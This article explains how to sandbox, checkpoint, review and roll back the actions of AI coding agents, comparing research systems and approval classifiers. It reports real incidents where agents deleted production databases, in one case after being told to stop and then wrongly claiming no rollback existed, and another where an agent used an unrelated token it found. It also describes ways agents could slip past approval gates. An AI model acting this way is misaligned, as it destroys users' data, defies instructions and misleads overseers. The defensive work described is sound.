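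Separating the history from the current tree also keeps file access fast. In a test that repeatedly overwrote ten files and took a checkpoint each time, creating and reading files became slower with each added checkpoint in OverlayFS and BranchFS, but not in YoloFS. OverlayFS failed at about 50 checkpoints because its list of layers had become too long for the kernel's mount options.

YoloFS saves only files, so the agent would have to restart the database server after a rollback. The conversation is less of a problem when the agent requests the rollback itself, because the request and its result are in the text it reads next.

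### Who or what notices the damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would use these checkpoints. They ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026, with YoloFS on the 11 projects where a routine command secretly destroys files. Claude Code had damaged 10 of these projects when it ran alone. The researchers gave it no extra prompt to look for damage.

The agent corrected itself in eight projects. In one, a linter whose source code wasn't available deleted two files. The agent judged this odd for a linter and rolled back. In another, a packaging command removed the source folder, the README and the licence. The agent rolled back at once, then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

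In the other three, the agent accepted the damage. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal for a deployment. An installer replaced two configuration files with production defaults, and a program that was supposed to fix the configuration reset it instead. In all three cases the changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them before they reached the base files.

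How well the command's behaviour was hidden seems to have made little difference. The agent caught two of the three cases where the whole script was readable and two of the three where the program was compiled. In the three cases it missed, the damage resembled the job it had been given. Catching such cases requires a person who knows what the deployment was supposed to do.

The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which probably made the damage easier to recognise, because the loss of two files stands out when a project has only a handful. Installing a package in a real project can change thousands of files, and a deleted source file would be one line in a list of all those changes. The test shows that an agent can recognise damage when the list is short, but a system for ordinary projects would have to group or filter the list first.

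In some designs, the agent doesn't decide when to take a checkpoint or roll back. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that blocks commands on a list of destructive ones and runs harmless ones such as `ls` directly. Before any other command, it copies the workspace. After the command finishes, it checks the exit code, a number the program returns. If the code is zero, which means success, the prototype deletes the copy. Otherwise, it restores the copy.

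Yan reports that all 20 induced failures ended in a successful rollback. But the rule treats any command that returns zero as a success, so if a linter deleted source files and then returned zero, the prototype would keep the damage and discard the only clean copy. The rule can also cause unwanted rollbacks, because a test suite normally returns a non-zero code when a test fails. If the agent edits a file and runs the tests in one command, a failing test would undo the edit, along with any report the suite had written to explain the failure.

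The copying also added a lot of time. In a 250 MB workspace, installing a package took 6.51 s with the prototype and 4.69 s without it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%.

### How often to take a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints cost time, and infrequent ones lose more work when something goes wrong. Young's approximation, a rule from 1974 for long-running computer jobs, balances the two. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, T the time between checkpoints and M the average time between errors. Checkpoints use up a share C/T of the working time. An error loses half an interval on average, so errors use up a share T/2M. The total is smallest when

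T = √(2CM)

If an agent makes a serious error every 1,800 s and a checkpoint takes 2 s, the best interval between checkpoints is about 85 s, and checkpoints and lost work together take up about 4.7% of the session. If a checkpoint takes 0.015 s, slightly longer than DeltaBox's, the best interval falls to about 7 s and the share of the session to about 0.4%.

The formula was designed for crashes, which stop the job immediately. An agent's error may go unnoticed for a long time, and every checkpoint taken in the meantime contains the damage. If the developer finds a deleted file after 10 minutes, she loses those 10 minutes plus half an interval on average, or about 642 s with the slow checkpoints and 604 s with the fast ones. The delay leaves the best interval unchanged in theory, but it removes most of the benefit of shortening it. Showing the effects of each command right away, as YoloFS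 does, would save her far more time than a faster checkpoint.

Agent errors also come from particular commands, so a checkpoint after each command that writes something is more useful than one on a timer. DeltaBox has an option to skip the memory checkpoint after commands that only read, such as `cat` and `grep`, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in one of its tests. It identifies these commands from their text. This method fails badly when harnesses use it to block deletions, but misidentifying a command does less harm here because DeltaBox still saves the file layer whenever something has changed.

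The number of checkpoints to keep also depends on how long damage goes unnoticed. With a checkpoint every 7 s, a 10-minute delay requires keeping more than 80, past the point where OverlayFS failed in Zhong and colleagues' test. If only one file is damaged, copying it from an old checkpoint is often better than rolling everything back and losing the good work done since.

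## Reviewing and approving what leaves the sandbox

A staging sandbox postpones the developer's decision about which changes to keep. After the HTTP library upgrade, the staged changes include the new version number, the edited source code, and anything an install script wrote unnoticed. She still has to sort these before they reach the base files.

### When to ask

A system can ask a person at three different moments.

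| Moment | What the person sees | What a refusal prevents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each command | The text of the command | Everything the command would do | The text doesn't show which files will change |
| When a program touches a path that no rule has settled | The path, the operation and the program's name | That one access | The prompt doesn't show whether a write is correct |
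| At the end of the session | Every staged change, with its contents | Any change to the base files | Secrets may already have leaked and requests gone out |

Asking for approval before each command is the only method that can stop every kind of effect, so it suits messages and API calls, which no sandbox can undo. For file changes, the prompts come too early, and they come so often that products exempt whole classes of command. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's "accept edits" mode approves `rm`, `mv` and `sed` inside the working directory as well as ordinary edits. Without staging, an `rm` approved this way deletes the real file.

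YoloFS doesn't prompt for commands at all. It asks about sensitive paths while the agent works and leaves everything else for the final review.

### Rules for paths

Each path in YoloFS has one of five policies. The last column suggests where the developer might use each one.

| Policy | Reading and running | Writing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Yes | Yes, as a staged change | The project folder |
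| `write-ask` | Yes | Asks first | The project's Git hooks |
| `read-only` | Yes | No | A shared dataset |
| `ask` | Asks first | Asks first | The rest of the home directory |
| `deny` | No | No | The folder with her SSH key |

A path without its own rule takes the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one. The developer can set broad rules and add exceptions, such as `deny` for the `.env` file inside a project otherwise set to `allow`. The rules can't give the agent access that her account lacks.

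Suppose an install script tries to open her Amazon credentials in the home directory, where the policy is `ask`. The kernel pauses the requesting thread and passes the path, the operation and the program's name to YoloFS's command-line program, which asks her whether to allow the access. She can answer for this access alone or turn her answer into a rule that applies from the next access. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access. The final review lists blocked accesses and rule changes next to the changed files.

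A rule is tied to a path, so it applies to every program that uses that path. The package manager may have a good reason to read `~/.npmrc`, a settings file that can contain an access token for the registry. But if the developer chooses "don't ask again" for that file, an install script can then read the token without a prompt. Approving one access at a time is safer for files like this.

### Counting the prompts

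Zhong and colleagues compared the number of prompts in 112 small tasks. Each task required one operation, such as reading, moving or searching files, on a path inside the project, outside it, or reached through a symbolic link. The agents were early-2026 versions of four harnesses, plus Claude Code with YoloFS.

| | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Inside the project | Outside it | Through a link |
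|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

YoloFS required less than half as many approval prompts as Claude Code, but about as many as Codex. Codex users approve running a whole command outside the sandbox, whereas YoloFS users approve access to one path. Codex's commands could also be hard to read, and the longest was 330 characters. Gemini CLI had a low success rate mostly because a built-in policy blocks paths outside the project.

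A script answered all the prompts, always choosing "allow", and "don't ask again" where the harness offered it, so the test doesn't show whether people would refuse the right requests. The count also leaves out YoloFS's final review, which is the most demanding step for the user. An ordinary session involves many operations, so the figures for single operations don't predict how often a developer would be interrupted in an afternoon.

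### How carefully people review

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show how carefully people read the prompts. Anthropic tested this in 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they don't explain why fewer testers refused later on.

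Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably reject a plan because they have changed their minds about the work, for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, correcting a plan is easy because no files have changed yet.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, which suggests that warnings alone won't help much. The respondents were volunteers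 describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. In more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy, respondents asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, and a staging sandbox partly provides all three.

### Automated approvers

Many harnesses now use a model to make the repeated approval decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without further checks, while a classifier reviews shell commands and most other actions. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, and withholds tool output because it could contain an attacker's instructions.

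In Anthropic's first published tests, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history on the server.

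In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it allowed. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product, but the gap is too large for a modest bias to explain. A separate test that Anthropic commissioned is weaker evidence about the classifier. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts against Anthropic's newest models succeeded in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off.

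A classifier that judges only the text of a command, like a command filter, can't detect what a project's own scripts will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an approver called Caper that judges commands by their effects. It runs each command in a container without network access and withholds the output from the agent. A model then reads a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. If the model refuses, Caper restores the container and tells the agent why.

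To test it, the researchers extended Zhong and colleagues' projects into 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks it has made a mistake.

| Who or what decides | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | – |
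| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The agent itself, shown its changes by YoloFS | 35.3% | – |
| A model that reads the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model with a report of the effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model read only the text, it reduced harm by treating every tool as suspicious, so it also blocked most of the harmless ones. With the report, it could distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones. The YoloFS result leaves out the user's final review, which could still have caught the damage before it reached the base files.

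These tasks hide the harm where a text classifier can't detect it, so they show auto mode at its worst. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approver, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The tests used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper covers only shell commands, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and tries to evade it.

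The wording of an approver's rules also matters. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested classifiers on 2,643 synthetic tool calls, with and without examples of what each rule covers and doesn't cover. With the examples, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of violations instead of 89.3% and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions instead of 30.6%. Beno works for Agent Approve, so independent results on real sessions would be stronger evidence.

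In a staging sandbox, an automated approver is most useful for actions that can't wait until the end of the session. If it misses a bad file change, a person can still find it because the change is staged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### An order for the final review

Reviewers tire, so the order in which the developer looks at the changes matters. She could work through them like this:

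1. **List every changed path.** The list should come from the sandbox and include deletions, renames, links and permissions. An ordinary `git diff` leaves out ignored files such as `.env` and everything in the `.git` folder. Git also records only whether a file is executable, so it wouldn't show that an agent had made a private key readable by every user of the machine.
2. **Read the files that run later.** Docker lists Git hooks, build files, editor tasks, shell scripts, and the configuration of continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests code after each push. Merely opening the staged folder in her usual editor can run some of them, so she should read them in a plain viewer first.
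3. **Compare the rest with the task.** She looks for changes that the task doesn't explain, and for parts of the task that have no matching change.
4. **Accept, return or discard each group.** Returning a file means asking the agent to correct it inside the sandbox.
5. **Test the set that remains.** The agent's tests ran with all of its changes in place, including the ones she has rejected.

Docker advises treating an agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Some sandboxes reduce the amount to review by protecting certain files during the session. For example, Anthropic's documentation says that in a Git worktree, Claude Code's shell sandbox blocks writes to the shared hooks and configuration.

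Suppose that the library upgrade leaves 40 changed files, apart from the dependency folder and the package cache.

| Files | What the developer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Git hook | An install script added it, and it runs before every Git commit | Discard |
| 1 CI file | The build now passes even when tests fail | Discard |
| 1 release script | Same text, but now executable | Discard |
| `package.json` and the lock file | The new version number and the packages it needs | Accept |
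| 14 source files | 13 use the function's new name, and one also removes a check on payment amounts | Accept 13, return 1 |
| 2 test files | One uses the new name, and the other now accepts any response | Accept 1, return 1 |
| `.env` | A different database address | Discard |
| 1 notes file | A correct line about starting the database | Accept |
| 17 logs and coverage reports | Output from the test suite | Discard |

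She accepts 17 files, returns two and discards 21. The discarded files include 17 logs and reports that she can discard as a group, so she has to read only the other 23 files. `git diff` would not have shown the hook or the `.env` file.

The two returned files show why partial acceptance needs care. If she discarded all the changes to the source file that lost its payment check, the file would go back to calling the library's function by its old name, and the program would break. The agent has to restore the check and keep the new name. YoloFS commits or discards the whole session, so she would first have the unwanted changes reversed inside the sandbox, then run the tests and commit what is left.

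The dependency folder may contain thousands of changed files, too many for her to read. She can discard the folder and reinstall from the lock file she has just approved. But unless she disables the packages' install scripts or reinstalls in a sandbox, the scripts will run again, this time on her real machine, and could bring back the hook she has just rejected.

### Applying the approved changes

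The YoloFS kernel module checks a program's root folder to determine whether the program belongs to the agent. If the root is the YoloFS mount, the module rejects the program's requests to commit changes, edit rules or answer prompts. This check works only if all of the agent's tools run inside the mount. The module would treat a tool server running outside the mount as the user, so the agent could commit changes through such a server if it accepts shell commands.

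Approval also has to apply to the exact contents the developer reviewed. If the agent or a background process is still running, it can change a file after she has read it. The sandbox should stop all writing before the review begins, then calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of the paths, contents and permissions. At commit time, it recalculates the hash and refuses to commit if the result differs. Git similarly identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history, so the developer can merge the commit she reviewed even if the branch has since changed.

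The base files may have changed too. Say the developer shortened a time limit in her own copy while the agent was renaming the function on the same line:

| Version | The line |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session | `client.fetch(url, { timeout: 30 })` |
| Staged by the agent | `client.request(url, { timeout: 30 })` |
| Base file now | `client.fetch(url, { timeout: 10 })` |
| After the merge | `client.request(url, { timeout: 10 })` |

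Copying the staged file over the base file would bring back the old time limit. Sun and colleagues' test would reject this commit because the agent first read the file before the developer's edit. Git would compare both new versions with the original, find that both had changed the same line, and report a conflict for her to resolve. She wants both changes, so she combines them into the line shown in the last row. Neither she nor the agent has run that line, so the tests have to run again before she commits.

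Changes can also conflict when they have no files in common. If she has added a file that calls the function by its old name, comparing paths will not reveal the problem, but the program will fail when it reaches that call. Only tests on the combined code can catch this.

Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems, and the commit they describe puts each staged file at its path. To detect conflicts, a tool has to record a hash of each base file when the agent first reads it and compare that hash with the current file's hash at commit time.

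A crash in the middle of a commit can leave only some of the changes applied. YoloFS works through the changed paths, installing staged files, moving renamed ones and deleting others. If two files have swapped names, it moves them to temporary names first so that neither overwrites the other. A power failure partway through could leave the project with the new library version but the old function calls, or leave a file under its temporary name.

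Replacing each file in a single step prevents half-written files, but a crash can still leave some files replaced and others not. To guard against this, the tool can record all the operations before it starts, keep the old version of every file until it finishes, and then mark the list complete. After a crash, it can either finish the operations or reverse them. The tool must keep the sandbox until it marks the list complete, because the sandbox may hold the only copy of the new files. Git protects its history in a similar way by storing the new contents before moving the branch to them. Updating the working folder from that branch can still stop halfway, but the developer can run the update again.

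### The pull request as a gate

When the agent works on a remote machine, the developer usually does the final review in a pull request, which proposes merging the agent's branch into the main one. She sees the differences, and the main branch doesn't change until someone merges. Build scripts and CI files can reach her machine this way, but ignored files and Git hooks can't, because a push doesn't include them.

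Claude Code's web version also restricts the push itself, through the proxy that keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. Anthropic says Git inside the sandbox logs in to this proxy with a credential made for that purpose. A malicious package that stole this credential could do far less with it than with the developer's own token, because the proxy would still check the repository and branch of every push.

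The proxy limits where code can go, but reviewers still have to judge the code. CI configuration needs particular care because it can run as soon as the agent pushes, before anyone reviews the change. If the agent has changed a CI file on its branch, the CI service may run the changed version with access to whatever secrets the repository gives it. An agent that has the developer's GitHub token may also be able to bypass review by merging its own pull request, unless the repository requires another person's approval.

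Even a well-configured gate depends on reviewers having enough time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment.

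Quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss security flaws and faults that take months to appear. An approval without a comment may still follow a careful reading. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational, also links such loads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

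He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can merge without human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. When an agent has changed files that will run later, it is sensible to require a person to review them. GitHub can require approval from named people for chosen paths, so a team could let an automated reviewer approve documentation changes but require a team member to read every change to a CI file.

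## Handling actions that cannot be rolled back

A review at the end of a session protects files because the agent's changes haven't reached them yet. If the agent has direct access to a live database, its changes there take effect before anyone can review them. In two well-known cases, an agent deleted a company's production database.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted the live database, with records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies, after he had told it to stop making changes. The agent could reach these records because Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps, did not yet separate development databases from live ones. The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but Replit's rollback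 feature restored the data when he tried it. Replit then began separating the two databases automatically.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it gave full control of the Railway account's API. Railway didn't ask for confirmation,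 and it stored each volume's backups inside the volume itself.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered it, but customers had no reason to count on that. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made on Railway's website. In a later post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Railway says that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay.

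Staging file writes wouldn't have saved either database. At PocketOS, a rule against reading the file that contained the token would have blocked this particular route.

### Sorting actions by what can undo them

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The flight is refundable, cancelling the hotel incurs a fee, and the email cannot be taken back. The right control for each action depends on whether it can be undone and what undoing it costs.

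| Class | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: the system can restore the earlier state | A staged file edit, an open database transaction | Let it run and keep the old state |
| Compensable: a second action offsets the first | A hotel booking, a card payment | Prepare the second action beforehand and run it if the task fails |
| Irreversible: nothing offsets it | A sent email, a permanent deletion, the reading of a secret | Hold it until the task is approved, or block it |

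The sandbox can usually delay sending an email, but a secret reaches the model as soon as the agent reads it, so the sandbox has to block the read. Replacing a leaked password stops anyone from using the old one later, but it doesn't undo what someone has already done with it.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the exact call. Before Railway changed its API, deleting a volume was reversible for two days on the website and irreversible through the API. Reversibility can also change over time, since a deletion with a 48-hour delay becomes permanent if nobody notices it before the delay ends. When nobody has classified a tool, the safest default is to treat its actions as irreversible.

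### Offsetting an action with another

Compensation comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a "saga", a long transaction that they split into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each takes effect as soon as it finishes, and nearly all have a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the system has completed j steps and the next one fails, it has run

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

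The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. In the travel example, if the car rental fails, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller still pays the hotel's fee. Other people may also have acted on the booking in the meantime, for example by choosing another hotel because this one was full.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. Their early agent system, GoEx, therefore runs the action and lets the user undo it afterwards. It looks up the opposite call in a table, and if the table has none, it has the language model write one. GoEx records whether the undo worked, so the model should be wrong at most once for each kind of call, but even one mistake is too many if the call deletes a production database. Developers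 can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

GoEx can test a proposed database undo on a small database that the model generates. Suppose the agent marks every customer without a recent order as inactive, and its undo sets the same customers to active. The undo would also reactivate customers who were inactive before the agent started. If the test database has no such customer, the undo passes the test and then corrupts the real data.

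GoEx's other method keeps the database's own transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the change. If the user rejects it, the database restores the old values exactly. Other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. Patil and colleagues didn't measure how well either method worked.

For actions that can't be undone, GoEx limits which services the agent can use. Patil and colleagues give the example of a user who would accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but wouldn't give the agent access to their bank.

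### Test copies, narrow credentials and separate backups

Many tasks don't need the production database. If an agent has to change a table's structure, it can write a script and run it on a test copy. The developer then reviews the script and runs it on the real database. She should mask personal data in the copy, since whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider. A script that finishes in a second on a small copy may lock a large production table for an hour, so she should also test it on a copy of realistic size.

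PocketOS lost the database even though it had a separate test environment. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation may not be accurate, but the token did work on both the test environment and the real one. A test copy protects the real database only if the agent's credentials work only on that copy. Keeping the copy in a separate account at the hosting company makes a mistake less likely.

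A credential should allow only the operations the task needs, work in only one environment, and expire soon after the task. A token restricted to web domains couldn't have deleted the volume, and one that lasted an hour would probably have expired before the agent found it. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's post, Railway now has a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to agree to a limited scope. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user called sungkhum asked what the company would change after the PocketOS loss, and another customer wanted API keys with narrower scopes.

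The real credential can stay outside the sandbox, as in the Git proxies described earlier. GoEx keeps credentials in a store on the user's device and can put a dummy key in the text it sends to the model. The prototype decides which credentials a task needs by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. This is too crude for real use, because users also name a service when they ask the agent to leave it alone.

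A proxy that only attaches a token to approved traffic wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which was a valid call to a legitimate host. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which all requests normally go to one address and the body names the operation, so the proxy has to read the body and block any operation that isn't on its allowlist.

Backups should be kept in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. The job that writes them needs permission to add backups but not to delete old ones. One customer who replied to sungkhum had set up a backup in addition to Railway's own. Restoring from a backup still loses any data written since it was made, so a rental company with nightly backups could lose a day's reservations. A delay before deletion avoids that loss if someone notices in time to cancel it.

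### How Cordon holds external actions

Some tasks have to affect the outside world, so no test copy can replace the action. Chen and colleagues built Cordon for these. Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon handles the task like this:

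1. **It opens a transaction.** Cordon intercepts each tool call just before it runs and assigns it to the current task. If the user gives the agent a new task or changes what it may do, Cordon starts a new transaction.
2. **It runs local changes in shadow state.** Cordon copies the project to a temporary folder, adds the task's earlier changes and runs the command there. It then records which files the command created, changed or deleted.
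3. **It puts external actions in an outbox.** Slack doesn't receive the message yet. The outbox stores the destination, the contents, any approval the message still needs, and its status.
4. **It tracks dependencies.** Every result gets an identifier, and Cordon records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary. The message therefore still counts as derived from a secret, even if it doesn't contain the key's exact text.
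5. **It validates the whole task.** Cordon checks the file changes, the pending actions and their dependencies against the user's permissions and its own rules. It can approve the task, reject it, or ask the user about a particular action.
6. **It commits or aborts.** Before a commit, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to apply. It then moves the file changes into the real project and releases the approved messages separately. If it aborts, it deletes the staged files and cancels the messages.

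The fourth step is the hardest because some dependencies pass through the model. If the model reads a key and later uses it in a new command, no file connects the read to the command. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Cordon misses such a connection or records one that doesn't exist.

Copying the project also delays the start of each command, and the delay is longer for larger projects. To limit this, Cordon leaves folders such as `.git` and `node_modules` out of its sandbox snapshots. The HTTP library upgrade changes mostly `node_modules`, so Cordon may not track most of that change.

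If Cordon crashes, the next step depends on how far the transaction had got.

| State before the crash | What Cordon does after restarting |
|---|---|
| Ready, with no record that a command ran | Aborts |
| Partway through running commands | Leaves the decision to a person |
| Validating | Validates again |
| Starting to commit | Finishes if the files still match its list, otherwise rolls back |
| External action still waiting | Keeps it waiting |
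| External action already sent | Doesn't send it again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed |

### Retrying without sending twice

An action that cannot be rolled back is difficult to handle when the reply is lost. Suppose an agent requests a refund for a customer and the connection drops before the payment company replies. The company may have paid the customer, or it may never have received the request. The customer could therefore get two refunds if the harness retries, or none if it doesn't.

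An idempotency key solves this when the receiving service supports it. The key is a unique label for one intended action, and every retry uses the same one:

1. The outbox stores the refund with the key `order-812-refund` and sends both to the payment company.
2. The company pays the refund and saves the result under that key. Its reply gets lost.
3. The harness sends the request again with the same key.
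4. The company finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again.

The harness has to create the idempotency key when the agent first requests the action and save it before sending the request. If the harness calculated the key from the text of a refund request, a retry in which the model changed a word would get a different key, and the customer would get a second refund.

The key works only if the receiver checks it, and ordinary email servers don't. After a crash, the sender may therefore not be able to tell whether a message went out. Cordon then records the uncertain state for someone to check. This avoids sending a duplicate, but the message may never arrive.

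Cordon also uses keys for its own operations, such as commit and rollback. It saves one response for each operation and key, so a harness that repeats a commit request with the same key after a restart gets the original response.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 harmful agent workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five types of risk, including writes to sensitive files, messages containing secrets and large deletions. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped every one before commit. They also wrote adapters modelled on existing defences, which stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm was done.

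The researchers built Cordon, the workflows and the adapters, and they chose risks that are visible only when a system examines several steps together. The result shows that examining steps together can catch such risks, but not how often they occur or whether the original products would have done as badly as the adapters. Cordon caught the large deletions because they exceeded a limit on the number of files. An agent that deleted one irreplaceable file would stay under that limit.

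On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate. The agent scored 90.0% on τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% on Terminal-Bench in both cases. Chen and colleagues treat the difference on τ-bench as normal variation.

For speed, they ran the 45 risky workflows under three approval policies. The times include waiting for approval.

| Policy | Mean time per task | Model calls in total | Approval requests |
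|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approve every request | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Reject every risk | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

Excluding approval waits, tasks took 25–28% less time with Cordon than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Cordon stopping harmful runs early, which saves model calls. That doesn't fully explain the numbers, because the policy that approved every request used the fewest calls. Harmless tasks would probably take longer with Cordon, since they have no harmful run to stop. Cordon's own work took 22–23% of the running time, again excluding approval waits. If that share were the same for harmless tasks, they would take about 30% longer. The researchers didn't report times for the ordinary benchmarks.

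In a separate test of local rollback, Cordon restored the files in 4.17 ms, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Resetting with Git and deleting the untracked files worked in 12 of 15 trials and failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

Cordon's protection covers only actions that go through it and whose effects it can observe. It rejects unsupported tools or records that they crossed the boundary. A plugin that contacts a service directly could send a message without using the outbox.

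### Running some actions and holding others

Atomix uses a small adapter for each tool to classify each external action. It runs reversible actions immediately and gives the agent the real replies. It holds irreversible actions and returns only a notice that they are queued. If the task fails, Atomix cancels the held actions and runs the compensations in reverse order. In the travel example, the agent gets a real hotel confirmation, but Atomix holds the email until all the bookings have succeeded.

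Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with an agent that tried to send 500 emails as part of tasks that later failed or became invalid. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, including a failed tool, a timeout and a decision based on outdated information.

| Method | Emails that should not have gone out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation only, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the steps | 200 |
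| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Like Atomix, two other methods that hold messages let no invalid emails through, so the advantage comes from holding the email. Those two needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The last row shows how much the result depends on the person who writes that adapter.

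In another test, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. The agent completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoints that restored and replayed the workflow. The other methods completed at most two. Checkpoints recovered from failed calls about as well as Atomix, but they would have sent some of the emails again. The researchers implemented the competing methods themselves in a common test program, so these figures don't describe commercial products.

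Atomix also handles several agents working at once. Say one agent cancels an order while another changes its delivery address. If both read the order before either writes to it, they can leave an order that is cancelled and also has a new address. Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource. A transaction T can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

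R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, and e(T) is the highest number among its recorded reads and effects. The condition means that no earlier transaction can still affect those resources. Atomix also aborts and retries T if anything T read has since changed. With four agents competing for the same orders, this prevented all conflicts, while unprotected agents caused about five per run.

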